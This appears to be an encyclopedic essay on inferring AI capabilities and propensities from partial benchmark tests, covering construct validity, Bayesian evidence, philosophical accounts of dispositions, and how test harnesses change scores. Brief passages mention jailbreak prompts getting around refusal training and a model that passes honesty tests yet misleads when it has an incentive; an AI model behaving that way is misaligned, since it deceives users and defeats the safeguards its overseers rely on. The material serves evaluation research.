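# Attributing capabilities and dispositions to AI systems from many partial behavioural tests

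## From test results to claims about a system

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems want to know what those systems can do and how they tend to behave. Nobody can directly observe an ability to reason or a habit of honesty, so evaluators test a system, score its answers and infer the property from the scores. Each test covers only some of the behaviour that the property would lead one to expect. Psychologists have made such inferences for over a century, especially in intelligence testing, and philosophers have argued about them when asking how anyone can know another mind. Most of the recent disputes concern large language models, which are trained on vast quantities of text to predict the next word or word fragment, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions.

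Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, the announcement of a language model released in February 2026, presented the model as a step forward in "core reasoning". Its evidence was a score of 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a collection of puzzles built around patterns that are new to the solver. Google described this as more than double the "reasoning performance" of the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, but the comparison was between scores on these puzzles. Later announcements use more tests but also base general claims on test scores. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, credited a newer Google model with "frontier-level intelligence". According to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, the company pointed to third place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and second place on the Vals Index.

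Suppose a model does well on several reasoning tests and someone concludes that it can reason. The conclusion may be right, but reaching it from the scores takes several steps, and it helps to name them.

### Performance, capability and propensity

An *item* is a single question or task in a test. In one kind of item, the solver sees the string abc change to abd and has to make the analogous change to pqrs. A *benchmark*, such as ARC-AGI-2, is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *Performance* is what a system did on given items under given conditions, and the 77.1% is an example. Changing the conditions can change performance considerably. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes models that solve many puzzles of the ARC type when the coloured grids are presented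 as arrays of numbers, but few when the same grids are presented as pictures.

A *partial test* covers only some of the behaviour we would expect from a system with the attributed property. International Mathematical Olympiad problems are a partial test of expert mathematical reasoning, since an expert also needs common sense, adaptability and some awareness of how her own thinking is going. All the benchmarks in this section are partial tests.

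A *disposition* is, roughly, a stable fact about what a system would do if the occasion arose, and a *capability* is a disposition to succeed at a kind of task. Capabilities vary with how demanding the task is. For example, a model might add three-digit numbers without fail but make mistakes with thirty-digit ones. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring AI behaviour, defines a capability more statistically, as an unobserved property that explains and predicts success across tasks. On this definition, having more of a capability always makes success more likely.

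A *propensity* is a disposition to behave in a certain way, and it varies with the incentives and cues in the situation. Free Press Journal reports Google's figure of a 99.2% pass rate for Neon on an internal honesty evaluation. That figure measures performance, from which someone might infer a propensity for honesty, but a model could score that high and still mislead people when it has an incentive to. Propensities also differ from capabilities in that more is not always better. For example, an investment adviser can be too cautious or too reckless. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) therefore gives each item a band, and a system shows the desired behaviour only when its propensity falls inside that band.

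### The steps between the scores and the claim

Concluding from a benchmark score that "this model can reason" requires generalizing from the benchmark's items to all items of that kind. A report on statistical models for AI evaluation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is the rate of correct answers on the benchmark's own questions, and generalized accuracy is the rate across the larger population of similar questions. Suppose a model answers 200 questions once each and gets 80% right. If the 200 are a random draw from the larger population, the standard error for that population is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 74.5% to 85.5%. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions even when the data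 don't show which would do better on new ones.

The formula assumes that someone has specified the larger population. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", a word Goodman made up for things that are either green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Both descriptions fit all the observations, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. Test items raise the same problem in a less artificial form. A model's success on a set of legal questions fits both "general legal reasoning" and "answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied". Adding a thousand more questions of the same kind will not show which description is correct.

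Changing the questions in a test can show that a score is accurate only for a narrower kind of item than the one named in the headline. GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on letter-string problems. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell rewrote those problems with a scrambled alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse. Those models are old now, and the result shows nothing about current ones.

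The claim also requires an inference from performance on one kind of item to the ability the benchmark is named after. Psychologists call the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure its construct validity. A benchmark's name does not establish this validity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai et al. (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Rankings from benchmarks that share a label, such as "reasoning", often agreed with one another no better than with rankings from benchmarks under other labels. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, was closer to those from the reasoning benchmarks than to those from the other bias benchmarks.

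A model may also reach a correct answer without using the rule a puzzle was designed to test. Mitchell's group gave three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, puzzles similar to ARC but simpler, and asked each model to state the rule it had used as well as the answer. When the answer was correct, the stated rule was the one the puzzle's designer intended about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the remaining cases, the models stated rules that were wrong or that fitted the examples using something irrelevant, such as the numbers that encoded the colours. A scorer who looks only at answers would count all of these as successes at abstract reasoning. Stated rules are indirect evidence of how a model reached its answer, though Mitchell reports that they nearly always matched the grids the models produced.

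People also infer from an ability how a system will behave in other settings, which is usually why they care about the ability. They often do this without argument, because the word for the ability already suggests the inference. When a person reasons well on a test, we expect a range of other things from her, and past experience with people mostly supports those expectations. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, warns that readers carry those expectations over to a language model as soon as someone says that it reasons. Whether they hold for a system with a very different make-up and history is an empirical question.

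Reynolds has a further objection, which applies even when each step has good support of its own. Write C₁ for one inference, C₂ for the next, and Warr for having enough support for the intended use. Then

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁).

Evidence that supports two inferences separately does not support chaining them together. A benchmark study might show that a model answers questions about legal texts well when it is given the texts. A law firm might show that it produces good memos when the model searches for sources and lawyers correct the drafts. Both studies concern "legal work" and both may be sound, but the first tested the model alone, while the second tested it together with a search tool and lawyers. The benchmark result therefore can't serve as a premise for the firm's result. A vendor's description of its product can't connect the two either. Reynolds recounts that sellers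 of legal-research tools advertised them as free of hallucination (invented facts or sources) based on how they had built them, but a preregistered evaluation then found hallucination on more than 17% of queries.

### The duck test and its opposite

Some people think this care is unnecessary, for opposite reasons. In the 2022 essay *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott describes two camps. The "duck test" view is that a system understands language if it behaves like something that does. The other view, which Trott calls axiomatic rejection, is that understanding has some necessary condition that language models lack, so they do not understand language, whatever they do on a test.

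The best-known statement of axiomatic rejection comes from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in 2020 that a system which learns only from the form of language cannot learn meaning. John Searle had made a related case decades earlier with his Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages fluently by following written instructions, without understanding a word. Trott points out that if models cannot understand, then a model that reaches human level on a comprehension test discredits the test, and psychologists who have used it on people for years have to explain why they considered it a good measure of comprehension.

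The duck test requires deciding how many tests a system must pass, and whether passing means doing as well as the average person. Trott suspects that most answers will be somewhat arbitrary. A system can also pass a test by relying on something other than the capability the test is meant to measure. Trott cites BERT, an early language model that did well on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. It had relied on words that happened to go with the right answers, and once researchers removed those cues, it did no better than chance.

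Trott sides with the duck testers, with reservations. His most useful observation is that one can agree with the other camp that a capability has a necessary condition without concluding that language models lack the capability. Understanding a story, for example, may require a mental model of the situation it describes, but whether a given language model builds one is a research question that experiments can help answer.

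### What the property is, what counts as evidence, and when to act

Both camps confuse what having the property consists in with what counts as evidence that a system has it. "If it quacks like a duck, it probably is a duck" is about evidence, as the word "probably" shows. "To quack like a duck is to be a duck" is about what being a duck consists in, and one can easily believe the first sentence and deny the second.

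The philosopher Ned Block's "Blockhead" shows the difference. Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up each reply in a database of all possible exchanges. It would say the right things, but most people agree it would not be intelligent. If so, intelligence does not consist in saying the right things. But the example barely weakens conversation as evidence of intelligence, because nobody has such a machine. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, note that language models produce text absent from their training data and have a limited capacity to memorize.

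People disagree about what reasoning is. On a demanding account that Millière and Buckner take from Paul Boghossian, a thinker reasons only if she takes her premises to justify her conclusion. A system without beliefs cannot do that, so if language models have no beliefs, they do not reason on this account, whatever their benchmark scores. Less demanding accounts require only general procedures that are sensitive to the structure of a problem, which a system might have without anything like a human point of view. Two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model reasons because they mean different things by the word, and more testing will not settle that disagreement.

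Once the meaning of a capability claim is fixed, test performance is evidence that further facts can overturn. Performance can overstate or understate what a system can do. A horse called Clever Hans convinced most of the experts who watched him in 1904 that he could do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading small changes in the questioner's expression. In the other direction, Mitchell's group saw models state the right rule for a puzzle shown as an image, then give the wrong answer because they had misjudged the size of the grid.

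How much evidence justifies acting on the claim depends on the action. A firm that wants rough drafts for a lawyer to correct can rely on weaker evidence than a firm that plans to file the drafts unread.

### Prior, odds and likelihood ratio

Since evidence comes in degrees, it helps to attach numbers to it. Suppose for simplicity that a model either has the ability in question or lacks it. The *prior probability* is how probable it is that the model has the ability before the test result comes in. *Odds* express the same thing as a ratio, the probability that the model has the ability divided by the probability that it does not. A prior probability of 20% makes odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the result is if the ability is present, divided by how probable the result is if the ability is absent. Bayes's theorem then takes a simple form:

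new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose that 20% of models like the one being tested have the ability. A model with the ability would pass the test 90% of the time, and a model without it would pass 30% of the time by shortcuts or luck. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the odds that the model has the ability from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. Of 100 such models, 18 of the 20 with the ability would pass, as would 24 of the 80 without it, so 18 of the 42 that pass have the ability. Even after passing quite a good test, the model is still more likely than not to lack the ability.

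The result depends most on the 30%, the chance that a model without the ability passes. If the test questions had leaked into the training data, so that such a model would also pass 90% of the time, the ratio would be 1 and a pass would leave the probability at 20%. If careful controls cut the 30% to 5% without changing the 90%, the ratio would be 18 and a pass would raise the probability to about 82%. Scrambled alphabets and Pfungst's experiments make a pass stronger evidence in this way, by making it harder to pass without the ability. Each further pass multiplies the odds again, but by the full ratio only if it doesn't repeat the same evidence.

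The two camps look rather extreme in this notation. Someone who rejects the attribution on principle starts with prior odds of zero, which stay at zero whatever the likelihood ratio. Someone who thinks the ability is simply the right behaviour must say that a system without the ability could never show all of that behaviour, which makes the likelihood ratio for the full behaviour infinite. But evaluators only ever see part of the behaviour, and a system could pass a partial test without having the ability, so even someone who equates the ability with the behaviour has to work with finite ratios.

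For reasoning in language models, the numbers in such a calculation are mostly guesses. They still help people find where they disagree, since one person may doubt the prior and another may doubt that the test is hard to pass by a shortcut. They also help people decide when to rely on a model. If relying on it brings a gain G when it has the ability and a loss L when it does not, relying on it is worthwhile on average when the odds that it has the ability exceed L/G. At odds of 3 to 4, the loss has to be smaller than three quarters of the gain. That may well be true of drafts that a lawyer will check, but it is almost certainly not true of a court filing that nobody checks.

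## Capabilities and propensities as dispositions

To estimate how often a model with some ability would pass a test, an evaluator needs a view of what it means to have that ability. Philosophers have mostly studied this question using simpler things than language models, and their favourite example is a wine glass. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, and its fragility seems to lie in what would happen if someone struck it.

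David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls the obvious definition the simple conditional analysis. In symbols,

x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s ⇔ (x undergoes s □→ x gives r),

where □→ means "if the thing on the left were to happen, the thing on the right would happen". Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006). If the definition were right, testing would be simple in principle. An evaluator would give the model the question and watch what it does. Lewis thinks the definition is false, and the counterexamples matter to evaluators because each is a way for a test result and the underlying disposition to come apart.

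### Finks, masks and mimics

C. B. Martin published an example in 1994 in which a dead wire is connected to a device called an electro-fink. The device senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live at that instant. By the simple analysis, the wire is live even before contact, because it would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, but it is in fact dead until then. The device can also run in reverse and make a live wire dead on contact. In both versions, the stimulus changes the disposition it should reveal. Lewis points out that a fast circuit-breaker does much the same as the reversed device.

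An AI fink is easy to construct. Suppose a provider's service loads an extra set of trained weights whenever a chemistry question arrives and unloads them afterwards. The idle model can't do chemistry, but the service answers chemistry questions well. A customer can learn what she needs to know by testing the service, but the same tests would mislead an auditor who wants to know what the stored model can do without the extra weights.

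A mask, by contrast, leaves the disposition in place but blocks the process that would manifest it. Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird described a fragile glass inside protective packing. The glass wouldn't break if someone struck it, although the packing hasn't changed the glass itself. Bird's other example, which *Teleological Dispositions* retells, is a poison that someone swallows before taking the antidote. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give an AI counterpart, a content filter that catches every harmful output before a user sees it. The model and filter together can't produce the harmful text, but the model keeps the ability to produce it, which the filter masks.

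Refusal training, which teaches models to decline certain requests, is a less clear case. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between outputs to guide further training. Harding and Sharadin think the underlying abilities mostly survive, because refusal training changes the model's parameters little compared with the training before it, a small amount of further training undoes it, and "jailbreak" prompts get around it. But refusal training alters the model itself, whereas the packing that protects a glass sits outside it. Philosophers disagree about whether anything built into an object can hide its dispositions. Sungho Choi argues that a glass with a built-in property that would destroy its brittle structure at the first blow would not be fragile at all, and several others have argued against him. If Choi is right, and the point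 carries over to built-in masks, then perfect refusal training would remove an ability rather than hide it, though the training that Harding and Sharadin describe was far from perfect.

A mimic produces the response without the disposition. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if struck, but it isn't fragile. The most familiar mimic in AI is a memorised answer. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2023 finding that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known collection of cause-and-effect pairs that researchers were using to test causal reasoning. The same can happen with any model whose training data include the test.

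Whether a roundabout route counts as a mimic depends on which disposition word we are applying. Lewis notes that HIV kills by disabling the body's defences, which lets other infections kill the patient, and everyone still calls it a lethal virus. Fragility seems to require a more direct process. Words for AI abilities probably differ in a similar way. If a model gave the right sum for every pair of numbers, few people would deny that it could add, however it did so. "Reasoning" is more like fragility, since many people who use the word care about how the model reached its answer.

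Lewis tried to repair the definition by saying that an object has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if the stimulus occurred and the object kept B for long enough, the stimulus and B would together cause the response. This deals with finks, because it holds fixed the property that the fink would remove. It doesn't obviously deal with masks, since the packed glass keeps its structure throughout and still doesn't break. Lewis prefers to handle masks by making the stimulus more specific, so that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing. He suspects that this and saying that the packing masks the glass's fragility may just be two ways of describing the same facts. Other philosophers add "under standard conditions" to the definition, which risks making it trivial if standard conditions are just those in which nothing prevents the response.

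David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that a glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible situations in which something strikes it. This allows for degrees of fragility and for exceptions, such as when a sorcerer or a packing crate keeps the glass from breaking, but nobody knows how to compare proportions when the range of situations is infinite. Anyone who chooses the questions for a benchmark faces a finite version of the same difficulty. *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (2021) concludes that no conditional account yet handles all the counterexamples well.

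Evaluators can work without a perfect definition of a disposition. Lewis says that the simple analysis holds as a rough generalization, because fragile things mostly break when struck. A test result is therefore decent evidence of a disposition, but evaluators should check for finks, masks and mimics before relying on it.

### Success when the model tries

Harding and Sharadin start from an old idea about human ability, that a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. In their running example, Kevin may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict could be luck, so to have the ability he must be right reliably. Failing because the room is dark wouldn't show that he lacks it.

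These two points suggest that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under at least one set of background conditions. For a language model, those conditions include the wording of the prompt and the procedure for picking each next word. Harding and Sharadin suspect that most people who build models think of capabilities this way, and they consider it too generous. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever she asks, then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it hasn't done any addition. If the prompt always contained the answer, almost any model would reliably give correct sums, and so would count as able to add.

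Their own analysis adds the condition about trying:

M can φ ⇔ under some background conditions B, M reliably succeeds at φ-ing on the queries where it tries to φ.

Here M is the model, φ is a task such as adding two numbers, and a query is one instance of that task. An output counts as an attempt at addition if it is better explained as aimed at addition than as aimed at something else, such as repeating a number from the prompt. "Trying" in this sense doesn't require intentions or a will.

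Harding and Sharadin turn this into a behavioural test in which the evaluator makes some changes to the input that matter to the task and others that don't. Replacing 23 with 24 matters, so it should change the answer. Rewording the question as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" doesn't, so the model should still output 57. The model instructed to output 57 fails when the numbers change. A model instructed to pick a random number between 50 and 60 is likely to fail when only the wording changes. A model can pass with wrong answers. If it answers 56 to every wording of 23 + 34, and 57 to every wording of 24 + 34, it is trying to add and getting it wrong.

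To test a model for a capability, an evaluator runs many queries under several sets of conditions and discards the outputs that don't meet a criterion for attempts, fixed in advance. The model has the capability if its attempts reliably succeed under at least one set of conditions. Suppose a model refuses 70 of 100 chemistry questions and answers 27 of the other 30 correctly. Its ordinary benchmark score would be 27%, but 90% of its attempts succeeded. That is evidence of a capability, though weaker than 90 correct answers in 100 attempts, and the 30 questions may have been the easy ones. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of queries.

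The distinction also helps explain why prompts matter. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt can get a model to attempt the intended task instead of another. In their view, asking it to write out its steps changes how often its attempts succeed. They therefore think a fair comparison of two models may need different prompts for each, because the same prompt can hold one model back more than the other.

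Harding and Sharadin raise several difficulties with their own test. In translation, almost any change to the sentence matters to the task, so an evaluator may have no irrelevant change to make. It is often unclear how much rewording is needed to rule out a memorised answer, especially when a company keeps its training data private. Behavioural tests cannot distinguish two abilities that always produce the same outputs, and Harding and Sharadin suggest looking at the model's internal workings in such cases. The test also fits short answers better than long ones, because a model may word a summary differently each time and someone has to decide which differences count.

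The hardest case is perfect refusal training. Suppose no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems odd to say that it can produce hate speech. The same problem arises for people who would succeed if they tried but are unable to try. Harding and Sharadin could borrow a solution from the literature on human ability. This solution requires that some action be practically available to the agent and that trying that action would lead to success. They suggest measuring availability for a language model by the probability that it produces a relevant output. That seems sensible, but it makes the line between "cannot" and "will not" depend on how small a probability the evaluator is prepared to ignore.

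### Measuring how behaviour varies

A yes or no is often less useful than knowing where a model's ability gives out. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, treat capabilities and propensities as relations between a system and its situation, which they write as

p(v | π, θ).

Here v is the behaviour of interest, such as a correct answer, p is its probability, and the bar means "given". The features of the situation that affect the behaviour, such as the number of digits in a sum, are represented by π. The features of the system that affect it, which the evaluator usually can't observe directly, are represented by θ. To measure a disposition, the evaluator keeps the system fixed, varies π and records how the probability of v changes. For the wine glass, v is breaking, π is the force of the blow and θ is whatever makes this glass weaker or stronger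 than others. The evaluator can find the force at which the glass breaks without understanding its molecular structure.

On this account, capabilities and propensities have the same form but depend on different parts of π. A capability depends on the *demands* of the task, and a propensity depends on the *incentives* in the situation. For example, if a user asks for malware, the demands are greater when the malware needs a longer chain of exploits, and the incentives change when the user claims it is for a good cause.

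An invented example shows what such a measurement gives. Suppose a model's chance of correctly adding two n-digit numbers is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(n − 10)).

The model then succeeds about 88% of the time with eight digits, 50% with ten and 12% with twelve. Its capability can be expressed in a natural unit, as ten digits, the length at which it succeeds half the time. The curve also predicts results at untested lengths, provided its shape holds there.

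Voudouris and colleagues set out four steps. The evaluator specifies which system she is measuring, hypothesises which features of the situation cause its behaviour to change, finds a way to measure those features, and varies them systematically while recording the behaviour. In their arithmetic example, the features are the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the complexity of the carrying. Performance could drop sharply at some number of steps or decline slowly as the numbers get longer, and the features might interact.

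The evaluator has to measure these features before seeing how the system performs. Otherwise "difficult" comes to mean "whatever the system gets wrong", so difficulty can't explain the errors. Voudouris and colleagues make the same criticism of most uses of latent-variable models in AI evaluation.

Their other illustration concerns honesty under pressure. Its features are how strongly the user justifies a request on moral grounds, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether there are signs that someone is monitoring the conversation. The curve need not rise or fall steadily, since a system can also be too honest for some tasks. Voudouris and colleagues offer both illustrations as toy designs and report no measurements for either. The honesty design records whether the system gives disallowed practical advice, but a system that accurately explains how to do something forbidden is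 being harmful, not dishonest. An evaluator could therefore follow all four steps carefully and still accurately measure the wrong propensity.

A single change to a prompt can also affect both demands and incentives. A long emotional plea may make a model more willing to answer a harmful question, but its irrelevant text may also make the question harder to pick out. Adding the same plea to a harmless question of similar difficulty would help separate the two effects, because reluctance to do harm couldn't explain a fall in accuracy on that question.

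The approach is attractive mainly because it might let evaluators assess cases that nobody should test directly. Engineers estimate the strength of a beam without loading it until it collapses. Similarly, evaluators could measure a model on safe tasks that share their structure with dangerous ones, then extrapolate. This requires knowing which structural features matter, and Voudouris and colleagues admit that there is no mature theory yet of what makes a problem hard for a language model. Until there is one, an extrapolation to dangerous tasks is only as reliable as the guess about what those tasks have in common with the safe ones.

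### Why passes and failures weigh differently

Combining the idea of trying with these probabilities gives a simple account of a test result:

p(pass) = p(try) × p(succeed | try) + p(not try) × p(pass | not try).

Suppose a model never passes without trying. A model that attempts 20% of the questions and succeeds at 90% of its attempts will score 18%, and so will a model that attempts every question and succeeds at 18% of them. We can't tell from the score alone whether a model is reluctant or incapable. The last term in the equation covers mimics, such as a memorised answer or a lucky guess.

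Cognitive scientists, following Noam Chomsky, distinguish *competence*, which is what someone is able to do, from performance, which is what they actually do. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows her language. Similarly, a model may be able to answer a question but fail it because the scorer required a different format, the prompt was confusing, or the model lacked a calculator it would normally have for the task.

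Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) give an example of how far a score can fall short of what a model can do. They worked with Qwen3-14B-Base, a language model that had not had the post-training that turns such models into assistants. They compared a smaller model from the same family before and after post-training, translated the difference in its internal activity into a signal for the larger model, and added that signal to the larger model's internal activity as it worked. The larger model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 61.1% to 71.3% without further training. Its post-trained version scored 67.8%.

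Balasubramanian and colleagues call a capability *latent* if prompting or this kind of steering can bring it out, and *absent* if the model would need training to acquire it. However, the signal came from another model and might have brought some of the ability with it. They found larger gains when the capability was already more strongly present in the model, which supports their reading but doesn't fully rule out this objection. Either way, it would be a mistake to treat 61.1% as the limit of what that model's parameters make possible.

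How much a pass or failure counts depends on the test. Suppose, as before, that a model has a 20% chance of having some ability. On a difficult test with an awkward answer format, a model with the ability might pass 40% of the time and a model without it 5%. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.05 = 8, which raises the probability that the model has the ability to about 67%. A failure has a ratio of 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, and lowers the probability only to about 14%, because the awkward format can mask the ability. Now suppose the test is easy and its questions have leaked into the training data, so that a model with the ability passes 95% of the time and one without it 80%. A failure lowers the probability from 20% to about 6%, but a pass raises it only to about 23%, because memorised answers can mimic the ability.

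On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, reliable success under one suitable set of conditions is enough to show that a model has a capability, but showing that it lacks the capability means ruling out every suitable set, including prompts that nobody has thought of. Testers who report that a model cannot do something dangerous should therefore say how hard they tried to get it to do so. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the amount of computing needed to bring out an ability through further training could indicate how hard the ability is to elicit.

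Propensities need a different standard, because people usually care how a system behaves in ordinary use. One bad output under an elaborate prompt shows that the behaviour is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often users would see it.

### Which system has the capability?

All of this assumes that the evaluator knows whose disposition she is measuring. Lewis imagines Willie, a weak pacifist with a very large brother who is neither weak nor a pacifist. Anyone who bothers Willie will be harmed, but the disposition responsible belongs to his brother. Lewis concludes that a thing's dispositions depend on its intrinsic properties, so exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions whatever their surroundings.

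Groups can have dispositions as well. *Capabilities* (Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues, 2024) describes an infantryman who can use GPS targeting equipment and another who can operate surface-to-air missiles. Together they can engage enemy aircraft. Similarly, a language model with a search tool may be able to answer questions that the model alone cannot.

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the mathematical function that its parameters and architecture compute. They count nearly everything around it, including filters and prompts, as background conditions, though they regard this as a convention. If evaluators always hold some part of the set-up fixed, it makes sense to count that part as belonging to the model. Voudouris and colleagues let evaluators choose what to count as part of the system, but insist that they state their choice. They compare this to hitting a glass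 inside a protective box, which measures the strength of the glass and box together, so the tester shouldn't report the result as the strength of the glass alone. They raise the same problem about studies in which people use an AI system to attempt something dangerous, such as hacking a computer, because the outcome may depend more on the people than on the AI.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a score can depend on the *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the test. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, describes the benchmark as a set of unfamiliar games in which an AI system must work out the rules and goals without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores, both dated 3 September 2026. On the Standard harness, which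 lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000. On the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000.

How the harness handled memory affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter with reasoning set to "none", 34 points higher than on the Standard harness with reasoning set to maximum.

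OpenAI and ARC Prize had already had this argument about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar gain from keeping the model's reasoning and condensing old material. According to The Decoder, the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, and OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical set-up along with the model. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

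On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, the higher score is good evidence of what Astra itself can do, because the adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, preserves and condenses the model's own earlier work and doesn't supply answers to the games. The Standard harness then seems to act as a partial mask, like an examiner who takes away a candidate's working after each move and lets her keep only a short note. If the adapter had planned the moves, it would be more like Willie's brother, and the capability would belong to the combined system. Lewis's principle supports the same conclusion, since the stored model is the same under both harnesses and the difference in scores therefore comes from its surroundings.

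This doesn't make the lower score a mistake. The 99.9% is more relevant to a company that plans to use Astra with OpenAI's memory features, while a company whose own software discards the model's reasoning should expect a score closer to 62.7%. Comparing models is harder. Giving every model the same harness may hold some back more than others, as Harding and Sharadin warn, but letting each developer choose its own makes it difficult to tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or better software.

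Mixing the harnesses is worse than either policy. The Next Web found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% on the adapter with Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. When both use the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

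## Belonging to a category by resemblance

An evaluator who has measured a system's dispositions one by one still has to decide whether they amount to reasoning or honesty. The usual argument is that the system resembles clear cases in enough respects to count as one of them. Philosophers and psychologists have mostly studied this kind of argument through questions such as whether a whale is a fish or whether a urinal in a gallery is art.

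### Definitions, and categories that seem to lack one

The traditional way to settle such questions is a definition that gives necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is *necessary* for belonging to a category if nothing belongs without meeting it, and *sufficient* if everything that meets it belongs. An odd number, for example, is a whole number that leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 2. Each of these two conditions is necessary, and together they are sufficient. In general,

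x is a C ⇔ x has P and Q and R,

with as many conditions on the right as the category needs. Resemblance counts for nothing here. The number 4 is small, positive and right next to 3, but that doesn't make it slightly odd. Definitions of this kind are also easy to refute, because a single clear member that fails a condition is enough, and so is a single clear non-member that meets them all.

Philosophers spent much of the twentieth century looking for such a definition of art. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Art* distinguishes definitions that appeal to institutions and art history from those that appeal to aesthetic qualities. Longworth and Scarantino (2010), in *The Disjunctive Theory of Art*, argue that every attempt has met counterexamples, and that knowledge, causation and emotion have proved just as hard to define. They take this as inductive evidence, though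 not proof, that art has no definition of the traditional form.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953, contains the best-known alternative. An imagined critic complains that Wittgenstein has described many uses of language without saying what makes them all language. Wittgenstein replies that they have no one thing in common, and asks the reader to consider games. Chess and tennis have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it doesn't win or lose. Chess and tennis both take skill, though of very different kinds. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but has hardly anything else in common with either. Wittgenstein tells the reader to look for a common feature rather than assume there is one, and expects the reader to find only overlapping similarities. He calls these *family resemblances*, because members of a family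 may share a build, a gait or an eye colour without any one trait running through them all. He also compares such a concept to a thread, which is held together by many overlapping fibres even though none runs its whole length.

Nobody has drawn a boundary around games, but Wittgenstein doesn't think this makes "game" a defective word. People could measure things in paces before anyone fixed a pace at 75 centimetres, and "Stand roughly there" is a good instruction even though the speaker has no exact line in mind. Anyone can draw a sharp boundary around games for a special purpose, but Wittgenstein says the result is a new concept related to the old one, not a discovery of what everyone already meant.

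This seems right as a description of how people use the word, but it helps much less with a disputed case. The psychologists Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, represent the pattern with items that have the features AB, BC, CD and DE. Each item shares a feature with the next, but AB and DE have nothing in common, and anyone can add EF, FG and so on indefinitely. If resembling an existing member in any respect is enough for membership, everything eventually belongs to every category. The philosopher Noël Carroll gives an example that doesn't need a chain. A carburettor from another planet resembles Rodin's *Gates of Hell*, since both are material objects, and probably in other ways too. A method that therefore counts the carburettor as art can't separate art from anything else.

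Anyone who argues that a thing belongs to a category because of its resemblances needs a rule for deciding what belongs, and that rule has to limit which resemblances count. Wittgenstein may never have meant to offer such a rule.

### Enough features, none of them necessary

A *cluster concept* has a limit of this kind, because it comes with a list of relevant features. Berys Gaut proposed that art is such a concept. On his account, as Longworth and Scarantino set it out, a list of features defines a cluster concept C when four things are true:

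1. Anything with all the features is a C.
2. Some smaller sets of the features are also enough, though it may be unclear exactly which.
3. No single feature is necessary.
4. Every C has at least one of the features.

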